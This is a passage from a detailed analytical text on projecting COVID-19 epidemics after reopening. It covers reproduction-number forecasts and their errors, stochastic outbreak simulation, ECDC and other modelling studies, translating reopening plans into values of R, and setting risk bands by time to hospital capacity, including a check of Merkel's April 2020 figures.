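| Likely stable | 25–75% of values below 1, and a 95% interval narrower than 0.5 |
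| Indeterminate | 25–75% of values below 1, and a wider interval |
| Likely decreasing | 5–25% of values above 1 |
| Definitely decreasing | Less than 5% of values above 1 |

Bhatia and colleagues used the four-week forecast to assign a phase to each future week, then compared it with the phase they later assigned from that week's data. The two matched in fewer than half of the weeks, even one week ahead. Most mismatches were mild, such as "likely growing" for a week that turned out to be "definitely growing". The forecast had the direction wrong in 14.8% of the mismatches, or roughly a tenth of all the weeks they classified. They conclude that the method reliably indicates the overall direction. That seems somewhat generous, since they measured it against their own later estimates of R, and a government about to reopen would want the direction to be wrong less often than one time in ten.

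They also compared the one-week forecasts with a "no-change" model, which predicts that next week's deaths will equal the average of the past ten days. The forecasts based on R had the smaller error in 74.4% of "definitely growing" weeks and 76.8% of "definitely decreasing" weeks. But the no-change model had the smaller error in 69.3% of "likely growing" weeks and 75.3% of "indeterminate" ones. The city in the running example, whose interval runs from 0.9 to 1.3, would count as "likely growing". For the coming week, assuming 100 infections a day would probably work as well for the city as a projection from R. Projections from R are more useful when the trend is strong, or when someone wants to know what a different R would lead to.

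The largest relative errors came near turning points, when epidemics switched from growth to decline or back. In early 2020 the four-week method forecast enormous numbers of daily deaths for some countries, because lockdowns were reducing R while the forecasts still used earlier values. The forecasts improved later in the year. Reopening could cause the opposite error, with the method projecting a decline while infections grow.

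Forecasting deaths also requires projecting infections over a shorter period than the forecast covers. Bhatia and colleagues put the delay from infection to death at about 19 days, so most people who will die in the coming week have already caught the virus, and deaths four weeks from now depend mainly on infections up to about nine days from now. The four-week limit is therefore probably too long for projections of new infections.

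Part of the error comes from the starting value. Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, tested ways of predicting R up to seven days ahead in Hong Kong between July and December 2022. Carrying the latest real-time estimate forward gave the worst results of the methods compared. Their alternative is to forecast cases and calculate R from the forecast. The best methods cut the error by more than half, but mainly for the same day and the next, when R had had almost no time to change. The latest estimate must therefore have been wrong already, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to recent cases missing from the data. Correcting for late reports would probably improve a projection that holds R fixed more than a sophisticated model of the future would.

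Other models let R vary within the forecast. *EPI-SST* (2026) keeps the structure of the renewal equation but trains a neural network to adjust the multiplier at each forecast step. Such a model can learn how epidemics have tended to rise and fall, but it can't learn from case counts that a government is about to open schools, so scenarios are still needed.

### Chance in small outbreaks

The projections so far treat every case as infecting the same number of people, R. This matters little at 100 infections a day, because people who infect nobody and people who infect five others roughly balance out. But when there are only one or two cases, whether an epidemic starts at all can depend on chance.

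In the simplest compartment model, the probability that one infectious person infects nobody is 1 / (1 + R). If R is above 1, the probability that the whole chain of infections starting with that person eventually dies out is 1 / R. At an R of 1.25, the chain from a single case dies out 80% of the time. The chains from ten separate cases all die out about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power 10), and with 100 cases the probability is practically zero. A fixed-R calculation starting from one case shows steady growth, which is the average of all possible outcomes, although the most likely outcome is that the chain dies out.

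Analysts therefore simulate small outbreaks many times with random numbers. A recent example is the outbreak of Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, that began on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026. Thirteen people fell ill and three died. Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, asked how many of the 149 passengers and crew could already have been infected when they boarded. They took values of R from an outbreak in Argentina in 2018–19 and simulated 45 days of each scenario 1,000 times. In the three scenarios that started with an R of 2.12, they lowered it to 0.96 from day 35 to represent the public health response.

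| Infected at boarding | R at first | 5 or more infections | 13 or more infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, late in incubation | 0.70 | 3.7% | 0% |
| One person, late in incubation | 2.12 | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| One person, already infectious | 2.12 | 42.5% | 7.6% |
| Two people, both incubating | 2.12 | 58.5% | 11.6% |

The infection counts in the table include the people who boarded with the virus. Although R was well above 1, most simulations that started with one infected person stayed below five infections, partly because they covered only 45 days. Andes virus takes an average of 18 days to cause symptoms, so there was time for only about two rounds of infection, and some of the small outbreaks might have grown later.

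The simulations contain some noise. When Subedi and colleagues ran one scenario twice, with 1,000 simulations each time, the share with at least 13 infections was 10.7% in one set and 12.8% in the other. Because of this noise, they could not tell whether the response on day 35 affected the chance of reaching five infections, as the difference was at most 1.1 percentage points. By day 35, many of the later cases would already have been incubating.

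Subedi and colleagues also tried to estimate R from the outbreak itself. They ran 100,000 simulations with different values of R and kept the 1% that best matched the weekly cases. The estimate moved towards the highest value they allowed, first when the limit was 3 and again when it was 4, because thirteen cases were too few to determine R. A region that has almost eliminated a virus and wants to reopen has the same problem, so a range of simulated outcomes at several assumed values of R is more informative there than a single path based on a poor estimate.

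### The European status quo projections

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, used a similar method for projections it published in 2020. The first set, in *Projected baselines of COVID-19 in the EU/EEA and the UK* (2020), appeared on 26 May and covered 31 countries for 30 days. ECDC fitted a compartment model to each country's cases, deaths and, where available, hospital data, then assumed that all the restrictions in place on 2 May would continue until the end of the projection. This fixes the rules and the contacts between people rather than R, which could still fall as more people became immune. Over 30 days, with few people immune, the difference was probably small.

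The model estimated that contacts had fallen to a median of 28% of their normal level under each country's strictest measures. With contacts held at their early May level, it projected falling cases and deaths in most countries, but flat or moderately rising numbers in some, such as Bulgaria and Poland. ECDC acknowledged that many governments were already lifting restrictions when the report came out, and described the scenario as "the best possible baseline" because more contact would probably mean more transmission. The projection could therefore be used as a lower limit for infections after reopening, but not as a prediction.

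ECDC also listed uncertainty about the values in the model, its structure, and future policy and behaviour. Its published intervals covered mainly the uncertainty about values. The report compared its projections with those of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research group, and the difference shows how much uncertainty the intervals leave out. ECDC projected that COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands would need 100 intensive care beds on the busiest day between mid-May and mid-June, with an interval from 80 to 120. IHME projected 580, with an interval from 460 to 840. Both assumed that distancing would continue for at least some weeks, so different policies are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

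By the time ECDC published *Baseline projections of COVID-19 in the EU/EEA and the UK* on 17 September 2020, contacts in about a third of the countries had returned to normal, and the status quo often meant few restrictions and rising cases. To project cases, ECDC also had to make an assumption about the number of tests, which it assumed would follow the trend of the previous six weeks. The projections of hospital admissions and deaths did not depend on this assumption, so they are safer to use.

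SPI-M-O, the British government's pandemic modelling group, took a different approach that month. Its *Medium Term Projections* (2020) covered the six weeks from 1 September. The group extended past trends, but used its own judgement about how transmission would change without new government measures and made assumptions about the effect of opening schools. This may well be more realistic than holding everything constant when schools are about to open, but it is harder to check because a wrong projection could come from the model or from the judgement.

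ECDC's *Updated projections of COVID-19 in the EU/EEA and the UK* (2020), published on 23 November, projected a return to the contact levels of 1 April as well as the status quo, which had previously been the only scenario. Many countries had just introduced new restrictions, and ECDC projected that nine of the 31 would not reverse the growth in cases with the measures they had. With the contact levels of 1 April, cases would fall in every country. The intervals were wide because the new restrictions had been in force for only days or weeks, so the data contained little evidence of their effect.

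ECDC also projected what would happen if the countries with new restrictions lifted them before Christmas. If they lifted them on 21 December, hospital admissions could start rising in the first week of January. If they lifted them on 7 December, the rise could begin before 24 December and would be faster, because more people would still be infectious when the restrictions ended. A status quo projection cannot show this difference, so ECDC had to assume how much contact would increase once the restrictions were lifted.

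## Turning a reopening plan into values of the reproduction number

A fixed-R projection needs a value of R for the weeks after reopening, before any data from those weeks exist. Analysts have to turn a plan such as "shops on 1 June, schools on 15 June" into values of R, and their judgement affects the result more at this step than at any other. They can keep the last observed R, multiply it by an assumed rise in infectious contact, build a new R from the settings or groups that the plan affects, or use past policy changes to estimate how far R is likely to move.

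Keeping the last observed R gives the status quo projection, which mainly serves as a baseline for comparing the other scenarios.

### Contact multipliers and room to relax

With a contact multiplier m, the calculation is

R after reopening = m × last observed R

so R reaches 1 when m equals 1 / R. The rise in infectious contact that this allows is the room to relax. It is 25% at an R of 0.8, but if the credible interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9, the room is 43% at the lower end and only 11% at the upper end.

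The last column of this table assumes that the estimate of R follows a bell curve around 0.8:

| Rise in contact | R if it was 0.7 | R if it was 0.8 | R if it was 0.9 | Probability that R exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 30% | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.35 | Over 99% |

A 20% rise in contact has about a one in four chance of restarting growth, which a minister who sees only the central estimate would miss. That chance is less certain than the table suggests, because the rise in contact is also a guess. The effects of successive steps multiply, so three rises of 10% would take R from 0.8 to 1.06.

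The multiplier refers to infectious contact, which combines how often people meet with how likely they are to infect each other when they do. If masks and open windows cut the risk per meeting by a fifth, people can meet 25% more often without changing R.

Analysts can make the multiplier less arbitrary by tying it to contact levels from an earlier period. *Controlling the pandemic during the SARS-CoV-2 vaccination rollout*, a modelling study of Portugal, did this for spring 2021. It started from 4.2 contacts per person per day in mid-March and an R of 0.67. Its scenarios returned contact to the level of the previous summer (5.9 a day), the previous autumn (7.6) or the time before the pandemic (12.6). If R rose in proportion to contact, it would reach 0.94, 1.21 and 2.01 respectively. A minister can picture "as much contact as last September" more easily than "a rise of 81%". But the same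 level of contact would produce a different R if a more transmissible variant had arrived since, as it had in Portugal, or if more people had become immune.

### How much room different places had

Anderson, Mulberry and colleagues, in *How much leeway is there to relax COVID-19 control measures?* (2021), estimated how far 12 countries, states and provinces could relax their control measures. They fitted a compartment model to reported cases up to 7 June 2020. The model divides each population into people who keep their distance and people who do not, and a factor f gives the distancers' contact as a share of normal. They found the threshold of f above which infections would grow, then divided the estimated f by it. A ratio of 0.8 means that the distancers' contact could rise by 25% before reaching the threshold.

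A given rise in f does not raise R by the same proportion. When two distancers might meet, f counts twice, because both of them go out less. People who don't distance are unaffected by f. If nobody moves between the groups, the result is

R = Rn × [(1 − e) + e × f²]

where Rn is the value of R with nobody distancing and e is the share of people who distance. Suppose Rn is 2.5, 80% of people distance and f is 0.4. R is then 0.82, and it reaches 1 when f reaches 0.5. If f doubles to 0.8, R rises to 1.78, whereas simply doubling R would give 1.64. Analysts who take a multiplier from one model and apply it to the R of another can therefore get the wrong answer.

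After the first restrictions took effect, contact in Japan and New Zealand was well below half the threshold. Germany, Belgium, New York and British Columbia also had considerable room for more contact, with a probability above 99% that contact was below 80% of the threshold. The United Kingdom, Washington State and Ontario had little room. Quebec, Sweden and California had none, because cases were still rising. For most of the places with little or no room, Anderson and colleagues calculated a probability above 70% that cases would exceed their earlier peak if contact rose to 1.5 or 2 times its level under the restrictions.

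Within weeks, by early June, the room had shrunk in Japan, Germany, New York and British Columbia and grown in the United Kingdom and Quebec. The damage imported cases could do also depended on the room. If one traveller started a chain of infection each week for six weeks, only a few extra cases could be expected in Japan, but up to about 100 in California or Sweden.

By late August, cases in most of the 12 places had followed the projections for contact at one to two times its earlier level. This is a weak test because the range is so wide that, in British Columbia, cases would have kept falling at one end and risen at the other. Sweden and Ontario had fewer cases than the projected increases in contact implied. Japan, which had started with the most room to increase contact, had a considerable resurgence after it reopened schools, cinemas and gyms, allowed larger events and subsidized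 domestic tourism. Governments can use an estimate of this room to judge how much contact can rise before cases start to grow, but not to predict how much a reopening plan will increase contact.

British Columbia's government nevertheless began using these estimates in April 2020, and Canada's federal government in September. Anderson and colleagues argue that their model is more useful than R alone because it can also show how better testing or more support for distancing would change the room for more contact. That advantage depends on whether the model attributes the fall in cases to the right causes, and it attributes most changes to contact.

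### New York: doubling transmission, with triggers

Albani, Velho and Zubelli (2021), in *Estimating, monitoring, and forecasting COVID-19 epidemics*, represented reopening in New York City by doubling their model's transmission coefficient. R rises in proportion to this coefficient if nothing else changes. The coefficient averaged 1.77 between 4 and 14 June 2020. One scenario held it there until May 2021, and another raised it to 3.54. In the second scenario, the city brought back restrictions whenever new infections reached 1,000 a day, which returned the coefficient to 1.77, and reopened once they fell below 200 a day.

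The reopening scenario produced repeated waves. As a rough illustration, suppose a city reopens when infections fall to 200 a day and restores restrictions when they reach 1,000. If R is 0.9 under restrictions and 1.8 after reopening, with a generation interval of five days, infections take about two weeks to rise to 1,000 a day and about 11 weeks to fall back to 200. The city would therefore spend most of its time under restrictions. A smaller reopening that raised R to only 1.1 would let the city stay open for about 12 weeks at a time.

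The 90% interval around the held coefficient ran from 0.27 to 4.69, so even the scenario without reopening included values above 3.54, the central value for reopening. The starting point was so uncertain that the difference between the two central paths is a poor guide to what the city should have expected.

The effect of the same multiplier also depended on what else changed. When Albani and colleagues doubled the coefficient for Staten Island alone and kept contact between boroughs and age groups low, the model produced no new wave. When they also let boroughs and age groups mix, it produced new waves across the city.

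New York entered the last phase of its reopening on 20 July. Up to 21 August, daily infections were stable and the estimated R stayed near 1, so transmission had not doubled. Albani and colleagues credit continued distancing and limits on how many people businesses could admit. The comparison ends before autumn, when people spend more time indoors.

They also tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. For 24 July to 12 August, it projected 6,262 infections, against 6,654 reported, and 297 deaths, about twice the 147 that occurred. They held the coefficient at its average for the preceding days, so the test supports keeping transmission constant for three weeks but provides no evidence for a factor of two.

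### Texas: a "low-risk" policy with 10.8 million infections

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing effects of reopening policies on COVID-19 pandemic in Texas*, assumed much larger multipliers and gave them risk labels. They fitted a compartment model to cases and deaths up to 28 April 2020, just before Texas began to reopen. Their "low-risk" policy multiplied the 30 April level of contact by two from 1 May, three from 18 May and four from 3 June, then by three again from 25 June, when the governor paused the reopening. The "medium-risk" policy added one to each multiplier, and the "high-risk" policy added two.

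They ran each policy with no further controls, with people quarantined and infections detected at 1.5 times the earlier rates, and with both rates doubled. The table gives the total number of infections by the end of the epidemic:

| Policy label | Contact multiplier | No further controls | Controls × 1.5 | Controls × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2 to 4 | 10.8 million | 1.8 million | 66,000 |
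| Medium-risk | 3 to 5 | 15.3 million | 9.9 million | 4.3 million |
| High-risk | 4 to 6 | 18.0 million | 14.1 million | 10.4 million |

Without any reopening, the model projected 67,000 infections and about 1,400 deaths. The "low-risk" policy gave the same result if the state doubled its controls. If the state added none, 37% of Texans were infected and nearly 50,000 died under the same policy, with a peak in late August or early September. Infections under the "low-risk" policy therefore varied by a factor of more than 160, depending on the added controls. Without them, the policy led to slightly more infections than the "high-risk" policy with doubled controls.

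The labels describe how much contact Yu and colleagues assumed, not how much harm the model projected. "Low" only means lower than the other two assumptions, and even the lowest assumed that contact would double. An official who saw the label without the table could reasonably think the policy was safe. Analysts who want to attach a risk label should first run the projection with all its assumptions, including testing and quarantine, and then label the outcome.

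Chiu, Fischer and Ndeffo-Mbah (2020), in *State-level needs for social distancing and contact tracing to contain COVID-19*, sorted US states by how much more each had to do to keep R below 1 with at least 75% confidence. In late July, Connecticut, Maine and New Hampshire were in the "low" category because their existing controls were enough, provided they did not reopen further. Florida, Arizona and six other states were in the "very high" category because they needed to reverse half of their reopening and increase testing or contact tracing. These labels depend on a model, but an official can tell from them what a state needs to do.

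Reported cases and deaths in Texas up to 31 July fell between the two "medium-risk" scenarios with stronger controls. From this, Yu and colleagues projected 4 to 10 million infections and 20,000 to 59,000 deaths over the whole epidemic. But they picked the closest scenarios after seeing the data, and in the model, more contact can offset stronger controls. The match therefore doesn't show that contact rose three- to fivefold. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that cases and deaths alone cannot determine all the values in their model.

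Chiu and colleagues tested projections from 30 April against data up to 20 June. Their 95% intervals contained 84% of the observations, but fewer than half in seven states. In Alaska, Montana and South Dakota, people resumed more activity than the model assumed, and in Iowa, Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota, they stayed at home longer. The data available by the end of April were too limited to predict how far each state would reopen or when.

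### Building R from settings and groups

A single multiplier scales all contact by the same amount, but a plan may open schools and keep offices closed. In *Mapping social distancing measures to the reproduction number for COVID-19*, Brooks-Pollock, Read and colleagues (2021) instead used a 2010 survey in which 5,861 people in the UK listed whom they had met the day before, where and for how long. To represent a policy, they removed or restored contacts in each setting and recalculated R.

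In this calculation, a person's contribution to R is proportional to the square of their contact hours. Someone with twice as many hours is twice as likely to catch the virus and then infects twice as many people, so they contribute four times as much. Two people with two contact hours each together contribute 4 + 4 = 8 units, but if one has four hours and the other has none, they contribute 16. Reopening places where a few people meet very many others can therefore raise R more than adding the same number of contacts spread evenly.

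The calculation also needs a starting value. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues used an R of 2.7 before the lockdown, based on deaths growing at a rate of 0.23 per day and an interval of 7.5 days. The rough rule gives this value, although they state the fixed-interval formula in their methods, which would give 5.6. The lower value is more plausible, because scaling everything up to 5.6 would put R under lockdown at about 1.45, even though infections were falling at the time.

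Their results were:

| Contacts allowed | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, schools closed to most pupils | 0.70 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Lockdown, primary schools open | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Lockdown, all schools open | 1.22 | 1.02–1.53 |

Opening primary schools thus corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.27, and opening all schools to about 1.74. Both figures assume that no other contacts increase. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues consider this unlikely because parents may return to work or meet at the school gate. Even with only primary schools open, a modest increase in other contacts would push R above 1. *The impact of school reopening on the spread of COVID-19 in England*, which compared eight ways of reopening schools in May 2020, found that less distancing in the wider community would outweigh the effect of reopening schools.

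Before English schools reopened on 8 March 2021, Munday, Jarvis and colleagues had more recent contact data to use in *Estimating the impact of reopening schools on the reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* (2021). A continuing survey had covered two lockdowns in England, one in November 2020 with schools open and one in January 2021 with schools closed. Adults reported similar numbers of contacts in both. Children met between 6 and 17 other children a day in November, depending on the region, but only about two in January.

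Munday and colleagues built tables for November and January of how often each age group met every other, and adjusted them for how easily each group catches and passes on the virus. The dominant eigenvalue of such a table is the factor by which infections grow per generation once their distribution across age groups has settled. Dividing the November eigenvalue by the January one gives the factor by which reopening schools multiplies R. From a baseline R of 0.8, they estimated that reopening all schools would raise R to between 1.0 and 1.5, and reopening only primary or only secondary schools to between 0.9 and 1.2. The ranges are wide largely because studies gave different estimates of how susceptible and infectious children are.

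### Tokyo and Osaka: cutting high-risk transmission

Jung, Endo and colleagues (2021), in *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions*, divided transmission by risk instead of by setting. They asked whether Tokyo and Osaka could return to normal while controlling only the places where one person infects many others, such as nightclubs. Japan had lifted its state of emergency in Tokyo on 25 May 2020 and in Osaka a few days earlier.

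Jung and colleagues assumed that most infected people infect nobody and a few infect many, as earlier research on COVID-19 had found. They approximated this pattern with two groups. Before the emergency in Tokyo, each high-risk case infected an average of nearly eight people and each low-risk case fewer than 0.1. About a fifth of the cases accounted for 96% of transmission. The scenarios restored low-risk transmission fully and cut high-risk transmission by different amounts:

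| Cut in high-risk transmission | R in Tokyo | R in Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| None (back to normal) | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 1.44 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.87 |

R was 0.63 in Tokyo and 0.48 in Osaka during the emergency, so a full return to normal would multiply R by 2.8 and 3.3, respectively. Only the 50% cut kept R below 1 in both cities, though only narrowly in Tokyo.

Halving high-risk transmission nearly halves R because the model assigns almost all transmission to the high-risk group. But that group comes from splitting a statistical distribution in two, not from data on where people caught the virus. A governor therefore can't use the results to determine whether closing nightclubs would halve high-risk transmission.

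Up to mid-July, cases in Tokyo followed the back-to-normal scenario, with many clusters in nightlife venues. Growth then slowed after the governor asked residents to avoid high-risk places and the city tested nightlife workers intensively. In Osaka, cases exceeded every scenario. R was around 2 from mid-June to mid-July, above the 1.58 assumed in the most pessimistic scenario. Jung and colleagues suggest that early outbreaks at live music venues had made people in Osaka cautious before the emergency, so the "normal" R was too low. If a period that analysts treat as normal already includes precautions, R after reopening can exceed its value in that period.

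### Learning from past policy changes

Analysts can also look at how R changed when governments changed the rules in the past. *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries* used regression to relate R to 13 kinds of policy between January and June 2020. It found strong evidence that school closures and limits on internal movement were associated with a lower R. But governments often introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

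Lifting a measure also does not necessarily reverse the effect of introducing it. In the ETH Zurich group's data from 170 countries, relaxing measures had more varied effects on R than introducing them. Some people remain cautious after the rules end, and others stop following them earlier. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* used phone-based data on people's movements in 52 countries and found that the relationship between movement and transmission changed in 80% of them after they relaxed strict controls. In those countries, movement had typically explained 74% of the variation in transmission before, but only 30% afterwards. A multiplier based on movement during a lockdown could therefore be badly wrong for the reopening, and would probably be too high, because transmission for a given amount of movement tended to be lower after controls ended.

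England's step-by-step reopening in 2021 shows how unstable such estimates can be even within one country. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* estimated R from a large programme of swab tests:

| Step | R afterwards | Factor of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1a (schools) | 1.39 | 1.82 |
| 1b (outdoor meetings) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 (shops, outdoor dining) | 1.07 | 2.71 |
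| 3 (indoor dining) | 1.28 | 1.20 |

The factor for schools lies near the top of the range that Munday and colleagues had projected, which seems to support their method. But R apparently fell by nearly three quarters after the next step, which also loosened the rules. Permission to meet outdoors can't have caused that fall. The Easter school holidays began at about the same time and may explain part of it, and part of the large rise after step 2. An analyst who used these factors as multipliers for another reopening would be counting the effects of the school calendar and random error as effects of the policy.

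Researchers modeling 2,924 US counties tried to isolate the effect of distancing. People keep more distance where infections are high, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead used rainfall, which keeps people at home whether or not the virus is spreading. They measured distancing from phone locations, on a scale from 0% (the strictest week, in early April 2020) to 100% (normal life in February).

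Their model also departs from the usual equation:

new infections = k × s × (recently infected people)^0.57

Here k is the transmission rate, which depends on distancing, and s is the susceptible fraction. Standard models use an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.57, twice as many infectious people cause only 48% more new infections, perhaps because infectious people share households and friends and so expose many of the same people. People's reactions to rising infections could produce a similar pattern.

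With this exponent, infections rise or fall until they settle at a plateau, so R = 1 is no longer a lasting boundary between growth and decline. The plateau, found by setting new infections equal from day to day, is proportional to k^(1/0.43), so a 10% rise in transmission raises it by about 25% and a doubling raises it fivefold. In a standard model, the same 10% rise could turn a slow decline into exponential growth.

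The researchers fitted the model to data up to 23 May 2020 and tested it on the next 75 days. The model predicted national cases well, but the version with an exponent of 1 did not. The test used the distancing people actually practised, so it did not check whether anyone could have predicted it. The researchers then projected cases from 7 August to the end of October under three levels of distancing. At the level at the time, about a 60% return to normal, reported cases would fall from around 55,000 a day to 25,000. With a 25% return, they would drop to about 9,000. With a 75% return, they would surge for two months and settle at nearly double the plateau for the 60% level.

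By the end of October, the United States was reporting around 80,000 cases a day, more than three times the projection for unchanged distancing. Distancing may have weakened, but even the plateau projected for 75% was well below that number. The exponent fitted the summer data well but probably made the autumn projections too low.

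## Setting the boundaries between low, medium and high risk

Once each version of a reopening plan has a value of R, advisers can sort the values into bands. Theory supplies only one boundary, R = 1, above which infections grow and below which they decline. It gives no reason to prefer 1.2 over 1.3 as the line between medium and high risk. To draw that line, advisers have to name a harm and a deadline, such as hospitals running out of beds within six weeks.

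### Time to the capacity ceiling

The capacity ceiling is the number of new infections a day beyond which hospitals could not treat all the resulting patients. Suppose the city of one million from the earlier projections has 320 beds for COVID-19 patients, one infection in 50 leads to a hospital stay, and the average stay is ten days. At 1,600 infections a day, 32 patients arrive daily and eventually fill all 320 beds, so the ceiling is 1,600.

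With a fixed generation interval, infections multiply by R every T days. If they start at I a day, they reach I × R^(t/T) after t days. Setting this equal to the ceiling C and taking logarithms gives

t = T × ln(C / I) / ln(R)

The city has 100 infections a day and a generation interval of five days:

| R | Days until 1,600 infections a day |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 284 |
| 1.1 | 145 |
| 1.25 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 34 |
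| 2.0 | 20 |

At an R of 1 or below, infections never reach the ceiling. Just above 1, a small increase in R makes them reach it much sooner. Going from 1.05 to 1.1 shortens the time by 139 days, while going from 1.5 to 2.0 shortens it by only 14.

I and C must both be measured in infections or both in reported cases. If C is in infections but the city's 100 a day are reported cases, and testing finds one infection in five, the city has 500 infections a day. At an R of 1.25, it then reaches the ceiling in 26 days instead of 62.

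The formula also leaves out new immunity, which matters most for slow epidemics. At an R of 1.1, about 8% of the city would have caught the virus by day 145, enough to bring R down almost to 1. In a simple model that includes this effect and assumes everyone was susceptible at the start, infections peak at just under 1,000 a day and never reach the ceiling. The times in the table are therefore too short when R is close to 1, which errs on the side of caution.

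### From times to bands

Suppose the city's advisers call a scenario high risk if infections would reach the ceiling in under 42 days, and low risk if this would take more than 120. Solving the formula for R gives the boundary for a deadline of D days:

R = (C / I)^(T / D)

For the city, the boundaries are 16^(5/120), or about 1.12, and 16^(5/42), or about 1.39. An R of 1.1 is low risk, 1.25 medium and 1.5 high.

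The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but they should at least leave time to react. In *Adaptive strategies to contain the COVID 19 epidemic*, a paper by modellers from four German research organizations, Meyer-Hermann, Pigeot and colleagues (2020) say that R can be estimated with reasonable certainty only after a delay of two to three weeks. A deadline of 42 days would allow three weeks to notice the growth, one to agree on new restrictions and two in reserve. The longer deadline might reflect the time a city needs to staff extra wards.

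Germany's first reopening shows how easily a timetable can be too short. Restrictions loosened from 20 April 2020, and the chancellor and state premiers planned to meet again on 30 April, according to *A fragile interim success*, the federal government's record of the decision. Meyer-Hermann and colleagues expected the effect of the loosening to show in reported cases only in the second week of May.

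The boundaries depend heavily on the current number of infections:

| New infections a day at the start | Low to medium (120 days) | Medium to high (42 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 800 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

An R of 1.15 is low risk for a city with 25 infections a day, medium for one with 100 or 400, and high for one with 800. Fixed boundaries on R therefore suit only one level of infection. A government that sets them in summer, when infections are low, and keeps them as infections rise in autumn will label high-risk scenarios as medium.

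The boundaries also suit only one generation interval. With an interval of three days, close to the CDC's value for Omicron, the boundaries for the city with 100 infections a day fall from 1.12 to 1.07 and from 1.39 to 1.22, because each round of infection takes less time. They also depend on the estimate of the ceiling, though less strongly. If the true ceiling is between 800 and 3,200, the line between medium and high risk could lie anywhere from 1.28 to 1.51, so the method is less precise than two decimal places suggest.

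Advisers could keep the boundaries fixed by defining the bands by time rather than R. "Under six weeks" means the same at every level of infection, and a minister probably understands it more easily than an R of 1.39.

The boundaries also depend on which harm they are meant to prevent. Meyer-Hermann and colleagues wanted infections low enough for health authorities to trace contacts and isolate cases, a much lower limit than hospital capacity. If the city's tracers can handle 200 infections a day, infections reach that limit after 16 days at an R of 1.25, and the boundaries for the same two deadlines are 1.03 and 1.09. Above the limit, tracing would prevent fewer infections, so R itself would probably rise. A plan that is low risk for hospitals can therefore be high risk for contact tracing, and if tracing is overwhelmed, hospitals may later be at risk too.

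When R is below 1, the formula also gives the time until infections fall to a target. A city that wants to go from 400 infections a day to 200 before reopening needs 16 days at an R of 0.8, 33 days at 0.9 and 68 days at 0.95. If the city reopens in small steps while infections are still falling, these times show how much each step would delay the next.

### Merkel's figures of April 2020

Angela Merkel made the best-known public use of this reasoning on 15 April 2020, when R was around 1 and she announced the first steps out of Germany's lockdown. AFP's *Each virus-hit person infecting fewer than one other in Germany* (2020) reported her warning that the health system would reach its limits in October if R rose to 1.1, in July at 1.2 and in June at 1.3. Quartz noted that she explained an R of 1.2 using five infected people, one of whom infects two others while the rest infect one each.

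The starting level, the ceiling and the generation interval behind these figures are unknown, but the formula can still test them. All three scenarios share the same T × ln(C / I), so the ratio of any two times depends only on R. At 1.2 the limit should arrive after 52% of the time it takes at 1.1, and at 1.3 after 36%. Counting from 15 April:

| R | Merkel | Formula, if 1.1 means 1 October | Formula, if 1.1 means 31 October |
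|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July | 12 July | 28 July |
| 1.3 | June | 15 June | 26 June |

Whichever day in October is right, the other two dates fall in the months Merkel named. Her figures are what one would expect from exponential growth with a fixed R.

This agreement does not show that October was the right date for an R of 1.1, because the date depends on how much infections could grow before hospitals were full. For hospitals to fill in mid-October at an R of 1.1, daily infections would have to rise 12-fold if the generation interval is seven days, 33-fold if it is five and 78-fold if it is four.

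Other German modellers thought there was almost no room for infections to rise. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *It's too early to ease restrictions* reported that an R of 1 would keep 10,000 intensive care beds permanently occupied, which the health system could just manage. Germany had about 10,000 beds available, so on this estimate any R above 1 would soon have exceeded capacity.

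The centre's figures seem too pessimistic. In the same scenario, only about 1% of the population would have been infected after a year, or roughly 2,300 people a day. To fill 10,000 beds, each infection would have to lead to more than four days in intensive care on average. Even if patients stayed for three weeks, about a fifth of infected people would have to need such care, which is far too high for COVID-19. The model probably missed many mild infections. Infections had also declined somewhat by the time Merkel spoke, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Two groups using the same formula can therefore put the same R in opposite bands if they disagree about the share of infected people who need a bed.

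Two weeks after Merkel's speech, Science Media Center Germany's *SMC Corona Tagesreport* (2020), a daily briefing for journalists, drew similar curves starting at 1,500 reported cases a day. It also found that an R of 1.1 was enough to overload the health system by autumn, but added that the outcome would be far less extreme if R stayed above 1 for only a few days.

Germany's R rose and fell that summer. *Mathematical modeling and prediction of COVID-19 cases*, a series of reports from Saarland University (Dings, Götz and colleagues, 2020), estimated a national average of 0.72 in May, 1.08 for twelve days in June, 0.86 until mid-July and then 1.33 for four weeks. At 1.33, infections grow about fivefold in four weeks if the generation interval is five days. Because R fell again, the date Merkel gave for an R of 1.3 was never tested.

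### German scenarios without fixed boundaries

Two days before Merkel's announcement, the Helmholtz Initiative, a group of modellers from several German research centres, had given the government three scenarios. If R rose above 1, the health system would be severely overwhelmed within a few months. If R stayed around 1, hospitals could cope, but restrictions might have to last for years. If R fell well below 1, infections could, on optimistic estimates, drop to a manageable level within weeks, and the government could then lift restrictions gradually. The group recommended aiming for the third scenario, with about three more weeks of restrictions.

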